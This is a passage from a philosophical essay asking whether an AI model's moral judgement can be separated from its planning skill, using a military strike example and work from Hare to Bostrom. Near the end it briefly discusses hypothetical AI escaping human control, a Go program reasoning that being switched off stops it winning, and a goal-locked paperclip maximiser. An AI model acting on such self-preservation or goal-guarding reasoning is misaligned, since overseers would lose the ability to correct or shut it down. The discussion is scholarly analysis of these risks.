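A model that predicts well can supply all the other numbers and also find better options. If the army can repeat strike B after a failure, with the same odds and the same expected toll, the chance of success rises to 91 per cent (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7) and the expected deaths to 2.6 (2 + 0.3 × 2). Strike A then ranks higher only if 0.09*V* > 9.4, which means the depot must be worth more than about 104 lives. Good prediction can therefore triple the threshold, but it can't establish how many lives the depot is worth.

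This fits Hare's advice in *The Language of Morals* that anyone setting out an argument about what to do should state the facts in one premise, as factually as possible, and keep the value-words in the other. The chances and expected deaths belong in the factual premise, and *V* belongs in the evaluative one. Hare also held that no imperative follows from purely factual premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that rule "doubtless too simple" as it stands, but the depot is a clear example of what he meant, since "Choose strike B" does not follow from any number of forecasts.

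Hare admitted that it would be nearly impossible to state the facts without using any word that might be evaluative. The figure of 12 deaths depends on who counts as a civilian, which is disputable for a driver who delivers food to the depot on some days and ammunition on others. So a planner may rely on value judgements without noticing, but these can be someone else's, such as those in an army manual's definitions.

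A planner can also get *V* from somebody else. The commander might state it, or the model could infer it from the army's record. If commanders have regularly accepted up to 20 expected deaths for the certain destruction of such a depot, the model can set *V* at 20 and recommend strike B. This value is again a fact about what other people value, and the model uses it the same way it uses the range of a missile.

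Nothing guarantees that the weight will be decent. A commander who values an enemy civilian's life at a hundredth of one of his own civilians' lives would divide both death tolls by 100. The depot then has to be worth only a third of one of his own civilians' lives for strike A to rank higher. If he gives enemy civilians no weight at all, strike A is best for any depot that is worth anything. In both cases, the planner's forecasts are as accurate and its arithmetic as sound as before. A commander could likewise set the weights in Reed and colleagues' ethical model to zero.

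Step 2 is therefore ambiguous. It is true if it means only that weighing civilian deaths against military gains requires a moral standard that someone has set. But the inseparability claim is true only if the model itself must judge, and the depot example gives no reason to think that it must.

### When one number is not enough

Many lawyers and philosophers would reject the calculation, because neither law nor ethics can be reduced to a single weight. The rule of proportionality applies to each attack separately, so on the calculation above, strike A is not excessive as long as *V* is at least 12, even when strike B is the better choice. A separate duty to take feasible precautions that minimise civilian losses favours strike B, but the protocol gives no formula for how much chance of success a commander must give up to meet it. Some acts, such as deliberately killing civilians, are also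 illegal whatever they achieve, whereas a score of this kind would justify them if the advantage were large enough.

Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* makes a similar point about cyber operations. The worst harms there include psychological injury and the loss of trust in public institutions, which accumulate over time. Filler argues that a human being has to judge whether these harms are proportionate, because measures such as engagement figures or a model's confidence cannot settle the question. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, makes a comparable argument about the decision to go to war. NATO's victory over the Libyan government in 2011 was never in doubt, and a good forecasting system would have predicted it, but the country then collapsed. Whether the intervention had a reasonable prospect of success depended on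 what counted as success, which Renic regards as a moral and political question that no forecast can answer.

These objections convincingly show that the formula's *V* stands for something much more complicated, which includes prohibitions, duties of care and ideas about what a war is for. But they don't show that these have to be the planner's own values. A military lawyer who privately believes that all war is murder can still advise correctly on which strikes the law permits, and so can one who doesn't care how many foreigners die. Both need considerable skill to judge what counts as "excessive", and they judge it by the law's standard.

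Filler fears that a system can work exactly as its designers specified and still do unjustified harm, and that commanders may mistake its reliability for moral judgement. If planning ability brought moral judgement with it, as the inseparability claim holds, Filler would have much less to worry about.

Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that obeying the laws of war is harder for a machine than it seems, because many of them are abstract. An instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0" needs no interpretation, whereas a principle such as treating people with respect applies in countless different ways, and most laws lie somewhere in between. Schieman also observes that soldiers who break the laws of war nearly always understand what those laws require. These soldiers can interpret abstract rules but use that ability badly, and a machine with the same ability could presumably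 do so too.

Sometimes no outside standard settles the choice. The commander may be unreachable, the army may never have faced a similar choice, and the experts may disagree, as Reed and colleagues' experts did about most of their dilemmas. The model then has no single verdict to predict. It can wait, or it can report the range of opinion and leave the choice to a human. If it has to act at once, something in the model must determine how much the depot is worth. Because nobody outside the model has set that value, the result looks much more like the model's own judgement.

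Step 2 is most plausible for a model that acts alone in new situations, since it needs some default way of weighing lives against military gains. But that default could be the caution of a good military lawyer or a willingness to win regardless of the loss of life, and the model could finish the plan with either.

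## Whether moral intuition comes from general learning

Step 3 of the argument is that a model's moral judgement comes from the same general ability as the rest of its reasoning. In one sense this is obviously true, because a single training procedure adjusts all of a language model's weights. But whether that procedure can produce anything like a moral intuition depends on what intuitions require. Psychologists and philosophers have traced human intuitions to feelings, an inborn moral faculty, a mixture of general-purpose brain systems, and ordinary learning. These theories lead to different expectations about a system that has learned only from text.

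### Feeling first

*The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) presents a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say that it was wrong, and then look for reasons. They suggest inbreeding or emotional harm, then remember that the siblings used contraception and didn't suffer. Many end up saying that they can't explain it but just know it is wrong, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

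Haidt's explanation is that a quick intuition causes the verdict and reasoning follows, mainly to persuade other people. He compares the reasoner to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. People also pick up verdicts from their friends without any argument. Haidt accepts that private reasoning sometimes overturns an intuition, but he thinks this is rare, except perhaps among philosophers. He defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, including an "affective valence", such as liking or disliking. If this valence is a feeling, a system that feels nothing has no moral intuitions, however good its verdicts are.

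Haidt's evidence includes a 1993 study in which he and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said the acts hurt nobody but usually called them wrong. Whether an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than what they said about harm.

This evidence is suggestive, but an objection Haidt raised to other research also applies to it. Other researchers had found that people who believe life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and concluded that the belief leads them to oppose it. Haidt objected that people might just as well hold the belief because they oppose abortion. Similarly, an act might bother people because they have already judged it wrong. Taboos about sex and flags are also the cases most favourable to Haidt's theory, which he presents only as a plausible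 alternative.

### A grammar of right and wrong

English speakers know that they can say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but not "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Few could state the rule, and nobody taught it to them. The linguist Noam Chomsky attributed such knowledge to an inborn language faculty. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, propose a moral faculty of the same kind. It produces moral judgements from who did what to whom, whether they intended it and what resulted, using principles that the person can't put into words. On this theory, all humans are born with the same principles, and each culture adjusts them, for example by allowing different exceptions to the rule against killing.

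The main evidence comes from about 5,000 volunteers, most of them from English-speaking countries, who judged imaginary accidents on a website. In each, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, Denise can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, and 89 per cent of the volunteers thought this permissible. In another, Frank can stop it by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path, and only 11 per cent thought that permissible.

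These two cases differ in many ways, so the researchers added a pair that differ in only one. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends the trolley towards a man on a side track. In Ned's case the man's weight slows the trolley, so hitting him is the means of saving the five. In Oscar's case a heavy object behind the man slows it, so his death is a side effect. Of the respondents, 55 per cent said it was permissible for Ned to throw the switch, and 72 per cent said it was permissible for Oscar.

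When the researchers asked people why they had judged the cases differently, only 30 per cent could point to any factual difference between Denise's case and Frank's, and 13 per cent could do so for Ned's and Oscar's. Many people therefore seem to follow a distinction between means and side effects without being able to state it. Horror at pushing someone can't explain why people judge Ned and Oscar differently, because neither of them pushes anyone.

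This is good evidence that people analyse actions unconsciously, but it doesn't show that they are born with the principles. Hauser and colleagues illustrate knowledge that people can't express with a baseball fielder who runs to the right spot to catch a ball without knowing the equation for its path, but fielders learn to do this by practice.

John Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) adapts an argument from linguistics to claim that children must be born with some moral principles, because they make moral distinctions that go well beyond anything their parents have taught them. This argument is weaker if children can work out a lot from a small amount of evidence.

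Some evidence also comes from infants, though it has weakened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a 2007 experiment in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it back down. The babies then tended to reach for the helper. But in a joint replication by dozens of laboratories, published in 2024, babies showed no such preference.

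### Looking for morality in the brain

If people have a moral faculty, brain scans might reveal it. In the early 2000s, neuroscientists scanned people as they read moral sentences, such as "We break the law when necessary", and sentences with no moral content, such as "Stones are made of water". Some used a closer comparison, between a shooting and licking a dirty toilet, which is disgusting but not immoral. In *Where in the brain is morality?*, Young and Dungan (2012) reviewed a decade of this work. Nobody had found a region devoted to morality, and the moral sentences mostly activated regions that people also use to process emotion and work out what others think.

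One of these regions, the right temporoparietal junction, helps people track what others believe and intend. Young and colleagues disrupted its activity with magnetic pulses while volunteers made moral judgements. The volunteers then gave less weight to intentions and more to outcomes, so they judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently. A system that people use to predict behaviour therefore also contributes to their moral verdicts, which is the kind of connection the inseparability claim depends on.

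The psychologist Joshua Greene argues in *The rise of moral cognition* (2014) that function, not mechanism, unites moral thinking. He compares it to the category of vehicles. A sailing boat and a bicycle both carry people but share few parts. His chapter *The cognitive neuroscience of moral judgment and decision making* calls the idea of a dedicated "moral organ" no longer tenable. Greene and Young (2020) still knew of no neural system that appeared to be specifically moral.

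A defender of the moral faculty could argue that brain scans might miss it. Young and Dungan set a demanding standard, under which a moral region must handle every kind of moral judgement, from cruelty to disloyalty, and nothing else. Hauser and colleagues never expected the faculty to work alone, and a small mechanism might still combine information about causes, intentions and harm into a verdict. Young and Dungan accept that this is possible but doubt that it is necessary. People can judge a cylinder's volume from its height and radius, and this doesn't imply that the brain has a separate faculty for volume.

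Greene's view seems the most likely of the two at present, but it supports step 3 less than one might expect. Even if no system is specifically moral, moral judgement may have several sources. Two people can reason equally well and differ greatly in how much a stranger's pain affects them, and on Greene's view both things contribute to their verdicts. In humans, then, the general ability to reason is one ingredient of moral judgement among several. (Studies of brain damage and psychopathy bear on what happens when one of the others is missing.)

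### Learning a rule from a few examples

The philosopher Peter Railton agrees with Haidt that moral intuitions are quick and involve feeling. But in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) he argues that as people learn from experience, their feelings adjust to the risks and benefits of what they do, often before they can say what has changed. He compares Julie and Mark to people who play Russian roulette and come through unharmed. Their luck doesn't make the game sensible, and someone appalled by what the siblings did may be responding to the risk they took. If so, people who can't justify their verdict may still have a good reason for it.

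Shaun Nichols, also a philosopher, gives a more exact account of how people might learn moral rules. In *Rational Rules* (2021), he argues that they do it by statistical inference, much as they learn the meanings of words. In one of his experiments, participants read examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule, then decided whether new cases broke it too. One group saw only examples of somebody doing the forbidden thing, such as a child putting a toy on a particular shelf. A second group also saw examples of somebody letting it continue, such as a child who notices a toy on the shelf and leaves it there. The first group tended to conclude that the rule didn't cover letting it continue, while the second applied the rule to both.

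A simple calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose that a narrow rule forbids *n* kinds of behaviour, all of them acts, and a wide rule forbids these and *n* kinds of letting as well. If the examples are a random selection of violations, the probability of any particular series of *k* acts is

(1/*n*)^*k* under the narrow rule

(1/2*n*)^*k* under the wide rule

After *k* examples of an act that breaks the rule, the evidence favours the narrow rule over the wide one by 2^*k* to 1, which is 2 to 1 after one example and 32 to 1 after five. A learner who first thought the two rules equally likely should be about 97 per cent sure of the narrow one after five examples. A learner who first thought the wide rule ten times as likely should still favour the narrow one by 3.2 to 1. A single example of someone breaking the rule by letting something happen would eliminate the narrow rule.

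This offers an answer to Mikhail. When adults correct small children, they nearly always object to something the child did, and hardly ever to something the child allowed to happen. A child who reasons like Nichols's participants will conclude that most rules forbid doing harm but don't forbid allowing it, even though no one has explained the difference. The child needs very little evidence because the absence of corrections for allowing things to happen is informative too.

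Nichols's calculation shows how a learner could choose between two rules they have already thought of, but it doesn't explain where the ideas of doing, letting and intending come from. Some of these ideas may be inborn without being specifically moral. The participants could also work out what the rule about the shelf covered without accepting it, so their inference shows only analytical moral competence.

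Intuitions that people have learned well can also be wrong. Someone who grew up in Britain learns to look right before crossing the road, but that habit is dangerous in Paris. Greene (2017) makes this kind of objection to Railton, using a distinction from learning theory. A "model-free" learner stores the value that an action has had in the past, whereas a "model-based" learner works out what the action would lead to this time. Model-free learning is faster, but it can favor an action that no longer has its usual benefits. An AI model that acquires its intuitions by general learning might therefore have bad ones, particularly in a kind of war that nobody has written about yet.

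### A learner that has only text

*Can We Understand Moral Thinking?* (2018) imagines Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, learning to think about moral questions as humans do. He would distinguish between acts and omissions, and care less about people's intentions when they did something disgusting. The essay says that nobody had any idea how to program such features or train a machine to have them. Language models have since made it possible to ask what training on text could achieve.

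If Nichols is right, general learning could achieve a great deal. The inference he describes requires examples of violations and some grasp of what the people in them are doing, and a large collection of text contains far more examples than a child will ever hear. A model trained on that text might respond to a new case without first writing out any reasoning, and its response would work like a moral intuition.

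Railton's account calls for more caution, because people adjust their feelings by living with the consequences of what they do. A boy who mocks a friend sees her face fall and may feel differently about mockery afterwards. A language model in pretraining is trained on descriptions of such scenes, but its penalty depends on how well it predicts the next word, not on whether anyone got hurt. It learns how people write about harm, which may not be a reliable guide to how much harm there is. Railton himself is fairly hopeful about machines, and in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) he treats ethical learning as something artificial systems might also do.

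The strong version of the moral grammar theory, as Hauser and colleagues describe it, holds that people have an inborn moral grammar and reach a moral verdict before they feel any emotion. Turning off a person's emotional circuits would then leave their moral judgement normal, though their behaviour would suffer badly. A machine without feelings could likewise have good moral judgement. It would still need the right principles, and if children can't learn these from what they hear, a general learner might not find them either. But a model that distinguished Ned's case from Oscar's wouldn't refute the theory, because its training text contains decades of philosophical writing about trolley problems, which young children haven't read.

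On Greene's view, a machine could do the same job as the human brain with very different parts. Its verdicts would probably differ from ours where ours depend on a part it lacks.

Haidt's theory gives the least support to the idea that moral intuition comes from general learning. Text contains people's verdicts and the arguments they produce afterwards, but not the flash of feeling that he thinks comes first. One could test what a model has learned with new stories like that of Julie and Mark, since the original is too well known. A model that has mainly learned people's stated reasons should approve of a harmless taboo violation when those reasons don't apply. One that has learned the pattern of their verdicts should condemn it and then have trouble explaining why. Even then, a follower of Haidt could say that the model has copied the verdict without having the intuition.

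Nobody can settle that last point from the answers alone. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that human-like performance need not mean a human-like mind. They treat moral competence as a separate question from whether a system understands or is conscious. The theories disagree most about whether a model without feelings could do more than copy people's verdicts.

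### Moral judgement without feeling

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement depends on feelings such as approval, guilt and indignation. David Hume, its best-known defender, thought that moral judgements resemble judgements of beauty and come from sentiment rather than reason. Lazar asks whether a language model that is morally competent but cannot feel anything would be a counterexample. He leaves the question open, and the answer depends on what the sentimentalist claims.

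If the claim is only that feelings cause moral judgements in humans, a machine can't refute it, just as an aeroplane doesn't refute the theory that birds fly by flapping their wings. More ambitious sentimentalists hold that judging an act wrong just is feeling disapproval, or being disposed to feel it. A machine can't refute this either, because they can say that it never makes moral judgements and only produces sentences that match ours. The reply is consistent, but it means that no amount of good moral reasoning by a machine could count against their view.

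The sentimentalist might instead claim that nobody can *tell* right from wrong without feeling. A machine that judged well without feeling would seriously challenge this view, but might not refute it. A woman who has never seen colour could learn to sort cloth by colour with an instrument that measures wavelengths, if people with normal sight had told her which readings count as red. Her success wouldn't show that colour words could have got their meaning in a world where no one saw colours. Similarly, a model might judge new cases well because its training text records the feelings of millions of people. Feeling would then be necessary for moral standards to exist, even if a system could learn them without feeling anything.

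Lazar also considers the possibility that a model's moral judgements might involve circuits that function like emotions, which would favour sentimentalism. He cites *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic.

A model has to represent guilt in some way to predict what guilty people write, just as it has to represent rain to predict what people write about the weather. Finding emotion concepts in a model is therefore not enough to show that they help produce its moral verdicts. Better evidence would come from changing one of these representations and seeing what else changes. If weakening the representation of disgust made a model more tolerant of harmless taboo violations without changing its answers about the facts, something like an emotion would be helping to produce its verdicts. That would fit Haidt's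 account of how people judge, but it wouldn't show that the model feels disgust.

The same experiment could help test the inseparability claim if researchers also checked whether the altered model had become worse at predicting how disgusted *other people* would be. If it had, its own verdicts and its predictions would depend on the same representation, and changing one without the other would be difficult. If its predictions were as good as before, the two would be separable, at least in the part of the model that was altered.

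### One way of learning, two abilities

Even if a model can acquire moral judgement through general learning, as it does its other abilities, this shared origin wouldn't make them inseparable. People learn chess and French with much the same mental abilities but from different lessons, so many people are good at one and not the other.

A defender of the inseparability claim may fairly object that chess and French have very little in common, whereas moral judgement and military planning share many ideas, including intention, cause and harm. The experiment with magnetic pulses suggests that interfering with a person's grasp of intentions changes their moral verdicts. A model that lost the concept of intention would presumably become worse at both moral judgement and planning.

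But abilities that share ingredients can still be separable, as Young and Dungan's comparison with volume helps to show. Someone who could no longer judge heights would misjudge the volume of a bucket and also hang pictures badly, but someone who had only forgotten how to work out volume from height and radius could still hang pictures well. Similarly, a model could keep the ideas of intention and harm, which it needs to forecast how a town will react to shelling, and lose only the tendency to conclude that the shelling is wrong.

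It is harder to say whether developers can make such a precise change. If a model had a dedicated moral faculty, they might be able to disable it. Hauser and colleagues expected damage to such a faculty in humans to impair moral judgement selectively. A general learner may instead spread its ethics across the same weights as its knowledge of history and logistics, leaving no obvious part to remove. That makes the inseparability claim more plausible than it would be if morality had its own faculty. But developers may not need to locate a model's ethics to change them, just as a teacher can correct a pupil's French without knowing where it is stored in the brain, and usually without making the pupil worse at chess.

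## Whether reasoning by itself leads to morality

Step 3 of the argument, that moral judgement comes from the same general ability as other reasoning, may also be a claim about reason itself. On this reading, any mind that reasons well enough will arrive at morality, however it learned to reason, as anyone who calculates well enough will get the same sum. That would make the inseparability claim much stronger. Engineers could then hardly train away a model's ethics without making it worse at reasoning, just as they could hardly train it to reject the rules of multiplication without making it worse at arithmetic.

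### The guard and the thief

Plato gave a reason for doubt in the fourth century BC. In his *Hippias Minor*, Socrates questions Hippias, a travelling teacher who boasts of his skill at arithmetic. Socrates asks who would be best at lying about what three times seven hundred is. The answer is Hippias himself, because an ignorant man who tried to lie might say the right number by accident. The same is true of other skills. A good runner can run slowly on purpose, and a doctor who harms patients deliberately knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake.

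The first book of Plato's *Republic* applies the idea to war. The man best at guarding an army is also best at stealing the enemy's plans, and whoever is best at preventing a disease is also best at spreading it unnoticed. So if justice is skill at keeping other people's money safe, the just man is also a skilled thief.

In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that if justice is a power or a kind of knowledge, then someone who does wrong on purpose is better than someone who does it by accident, and only a good man could do wrong on purpose. Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates admits that he can't accept it either. But Socrates qualifies his conclusion about the man who does wrong willingly with the words "if there be such a man". In other dialogues he argues that there isn't, since nobody who knows what is good chooses what is bad.

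A defender of the inseparability claim could use that to argue that knowledge of good and evil may be the one kind of knowledge its owner can't misuse. But other skills could still be misused, and someone without knowledge of good and evil could still know how to capture a town.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle agrees that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who can't help it. But he thinks a deliberate mistake is worse than an unwilling one where practical wisdom is concerned, and he concludes that practical wisdom is not a craft. He describes it as the ability to deliberate well about what makes a human life good as a whole, and gives Pericles, the Athenian statesman and general, as an example of someone who had it.

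Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to reach whatever goal one has set. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble but not if it is bad. A clever bad man can deliberate correctly and get what he wanted, although what he gets is a great evil. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, since good intentions alone don't achieve much. It also requires virtue, because reasoning about what to do starts from a view of what is best, and wickedness distorts that view. Aristotle thinks virtue in the strict sense also requires practical wisdom, even though people may be born brave or fair.

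Aristotle therefore supports half of the inseparability claim. On his view, practical wisdom and virtue can't exist without each other, but cleverness can exist without either. In the earlier example, a planner wants to take a town and could do it faster by shelling a district full of civilians. If the planner asks a model only for the fastest way, the model needs only cleverness to answer.

A defender could object that armies need more than this, because someone has to decide whether the town is worth taking and what kind of peace should follow, and a merely clever general may win battles that ruin his own country. That is a good reason for an army to want a wise adviser, but it doesn't show that a clever adviser will be wise. Aristotle observes that young men can become excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because wisdom takes experience of particular cases. He says that young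 students of philosophy and natural science also lack conviction and "merely use the proper language", which is much the same as what sceptics say about language models.

### Four arguments from reason to morality

Many later philosophers have thought that reason has a larger role in morality than Aristotle gave it. Immanuel Kant, Alan Gewirth, Christine Korsgaard and Peter Singer each tried to show that an agent who reasons consistently must take other people into account.

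Kant comes closest to the idea of a single source. In the preface to his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he writes that practical and theoretical reason must in the end be the same reason, applied to different things. He argues, roughly, that reasoning requires principles that hold for everyone. If the evidence justifies one scout in believing that a bridge is mined, it justifies any other scout who has the same evidence. Someone reasoning about how to act must likewise ask whether the principle behind the act could hold for everyone. Suppose a man considers borrowing money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. His principle is to make false promises whenever he needs money. If everyone did that, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow money that way. He can't consistently will that everyone should act on his principle, so acting on it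 would be contrary to reason.

Critics most often dispute the step from saying that a principle holds for everyone to saying that the agent must be able to *want* everyone to follow it. An egoist can accept that if he has reason to put his own interests first, so does everyone else, without wanting them to do so. A poker player who thinks everyone at the table has reason to bluff doesn't have to hope the others' bluffs succeed.

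Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to start from even less. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he begins with what anyone who acts at all must claim on their own behalf. An agent is supposed to reason like this:

- I act for some purpose, which I regard as good.
- I can't achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must have these.
- Therefore I have a right to them, and other people ought not to take them away.
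- My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
- Therefore every agent with purposes has the same right, and I ought not to take away their freedom and well-being.

According to Gewirth, anyone who accepts the earlier steps of the argument but rejects its conclusion contradicts themselves. Critics including Bernard Williams and Alasdair MacIntyre object to the step from needing something to having a right to it. A commander who needs a mountain road for his supplies will fight to keep it open, but he doesn't usually think the enemy violates his rights by trying to cut it. Gewirth replies that an agent who claims no right must accept that others may interfere, and therefore that he may have to do without things he has said he must have. But if "must" only expresses a need, the commander can say without contradiction that he must have the road and that the enemy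 may try to take it.

The argument also applies only to beings that act for their own purposes. If a language model merely carries out its users' purposes, it does not have to accept the argument's first line.

Christine Korsgaard, an American follower of Kant, argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that reasons are public. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons for what they do. She thinks they can treat their own choices as a source of reasons only if they value their own humanity. To explain why they should also value other people's humanity, she draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language whose words only one person could ever understand. She thinks reasons are like the meanings of words in that people can share them and they have force for anyone who grasps them. Someone hurting a stranger who cries "Stop!"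 can't hear the word as mere noise, and Korsgaard holds that understanding it already gives him a reason to stop.

The dispute is over whether understanding someone else's reason gives you that reason too. A chess player can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to let him. Korsgaard could reply that the two players do share a reason, since each wants the other to try to win. Enemies in a war seldom share such a wish, and a planner who understands why the enemy wants a bridge will be better at keeping it from them.

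Singer's argument is more historical. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he points out that people who live in groups have to defend their conduct to one another with reasons that don't simply favour themselves, because "it suits me" convinces nobody else. Once they accept that their own interests count no more than those of others in their village, they can ask why the next village should count for less. If they find no relevant difference, they should extend their concern to that village too, and eventually to all humans and to animals. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on can't know in advance how far it will take them.

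The weak point is that there are other ways to be consistent. A man who finds no good reason for treating two villages differently could start caring about both, but he could also decide that his concern for his own village was only ever a preference. Or he might find a difference that satisfies him, as people at war often do. Singer's argument is more relevant to language models than the other three, because it describes a tendency rather than offering a logical proof, and because models learn from text in which people constantly justify themselves to others. A model that has learned to continue such arguments may well be good at extending them to more people, but it has presumably also learned the excuses people use to stop doing so.

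Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it shows only that an agent who disregards other people is inconsistent. Inconsistent people do complicated work all the time, and a commander who contradicted himself in the way Gewirth describes could still plan an effective bombardment. Step 5 claims that nobody can remove a model's ethics without making it less able. To support that claim, a rationalist would also have to show that inconsistency about ethics damages other kinds of reasoning, which none of the four arguments does.

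### Hume on what reason can do

Hume thought that reason could not produce morality in any of these ways. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that reason never moves anyone by itself. People therefore can't follow reason against their passions, though they are commonly thought virtuous to the extent that they do. A merchant uses arithmetic to work out what he owes, but he does the sum because he wants to settle his debts. Similarly, people use their knowledge of causes to get something only if they want it.

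Reason can still end a desire indirectly, by exposing a mistake. A man who wants a piece of fruit because he expects it to be delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. But if a desire involves no mistake about the facts or the means, it isn't contrary to reason. Hume says that even preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger would not be contrary to reason.

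Later in the *Treatise*, Hume argues that moral convictions can't come from reason alone, because they affect what people do and reason alone can't. He compares a man who murders his father with an oak seedling that grows up and kills its parent tree. The relation between parent and offspring is the same in both cases, yet nobody blames the young tree. Hume concludes that the wrongness of the murder can't consist in any relation that we discover by reason. Kant's followers would say that he has left out the important difference, which is that only the murderer acts on a principle.

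A rationalist can object that Hume assumes from the start that reason deals only with facts, logic and the means to our ends. Derek Parfit makes this objection persuasive by imagining a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is completely indifferent to any pain that will occur on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He has made no mistake about the facts, so Hume has no grounds for calling him unreasonable, but he certainly seems unreasonable. If indifference to one's own pain on Tuesdays can be unreasonable, indifference to the pain of foreigners might be too.

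In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the same character to distinguish rationality from intelligence. He takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but points out that the man might be extremely good at planning, and therefore very intelligent in one important sense.

Kant would probably have agreed about that, although he disagreed with Hume about reason. He begins the *Groundwork* by warning that intelligence can do great harm in someone without a good will, and that a cool head makes a scoundrel more dangerous. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he says that even a people of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent. Each would want laws for protection but would secretly like to be exempt. A well-designed constitution would make their selfish aims hold one another in check, so that in public they would behave as if they had no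 bad intentions. So Kant, who held that reason is a single faculty, also thought that beings with no moral goodness could solve one of the hardest problems in politics.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis resembles Aristotle's point about cleverness, but it covers every possible agent. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and "final goal" to mean a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant agent could therefore, in principle, want only to count the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

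Hume's theory supports the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Suppose Hume was wrong and some beliefs about right and wrong do motivate whoever holds them. A highly intelligent agent might still never acquire those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them.

If intelligence is defined this way, as skill at pursuing goals, the thesis is hard to deny but weaker than it seems, since we would expect such a skill to serve almost any goal. The harder question is whether an agent with only this kind of intelligence could do something as complicated as commanding an army.

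### Whether an intelligent agent would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about dangerous AI rely on two different ideas of intelligence. When these people predict that machines will escape human control, they mean general intelligence, like a human's but greater. When they say that an intelligent machine could have any goal, they mean only skill at pursuing a goal that somebody has given it.

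Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine limited to the soldier's kind of thinking could threaten humanity, but they think a machine that could think like the general should also be able to ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. They imagine a program built to win at the board game Go. If it can work out that it won't win once someone has switched it off, they see no good reason why it couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning.

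This supports the inseparability claim better than the four rationalist arguments do, because it starts from what generals have to do. But the general in the example gives up a lesser goal, winning the battle, because a greater one, winning the war, requires it. She can do this without asking whether the war is just, and many capable generals have left that question to their governments.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) defends the orthogonality thesis against Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He accepts that a highly intelligent machine could consider whether to change its final goal, but argues that it would rarely do so. It needs a standard to compare two goals, and its current goal is the only standard it has. Suppose that a machine's only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and it predicts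 that it will make a billion if it keeps this goal and a thousand if it switches to protecting ecosystems. It will keep the goal, even if it understands every argument for protecting ecosystems.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the first machine adopts ecosystem protection as its goal. It might also threaten to destroy the first machine and every paperclip it finds if the first machine refuses. The first machine would agree immediately, but only for the sake of the paperclips.

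The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine built to maximise paperclips couldn't realise that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, maximising paperclips had never really been its final goal. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that intelligent agents can have fixed final goals. Human beings give us a reason to doubt that assumption. Müller and Cannon observe that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Häggström suggests that people are flexible because they don't clearly know what their final goals are.

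Language models may be more like people than like the paperclip machine in this respect. A model that can play many characters has no obvious single goal for judging every proposed change. Häggström's argument therefore gives little reason to expect a language model to keep a goal, whether good or bad.

Müller and Cannon also concede that the orthogonality thesis is true of intelligence that only serves given goals, and that highly capable machines of this kind could do great damage if people design or use them badly. This weakens the inseparability claim. A military planning system could be one of these machines, and it can be useful to an army without being able to escape human control.

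### If there are moral facts

If it is a fact that shelling civilians is wrong, whatever anyone wants or believes, a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover it, as it might discover a theorem, and act on it. Häggström calls this hope the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it requires three disputed claims to be true together. The first is moral realism, the view that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's goals. The second is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths. The third is a strong form of internalism, the view that anyone who knows them will be moved to act on them. Häggström is sceptical but accepts that if all three are true, most of his argument fails. If the claims were independent and each had a 60 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 22 per cent.

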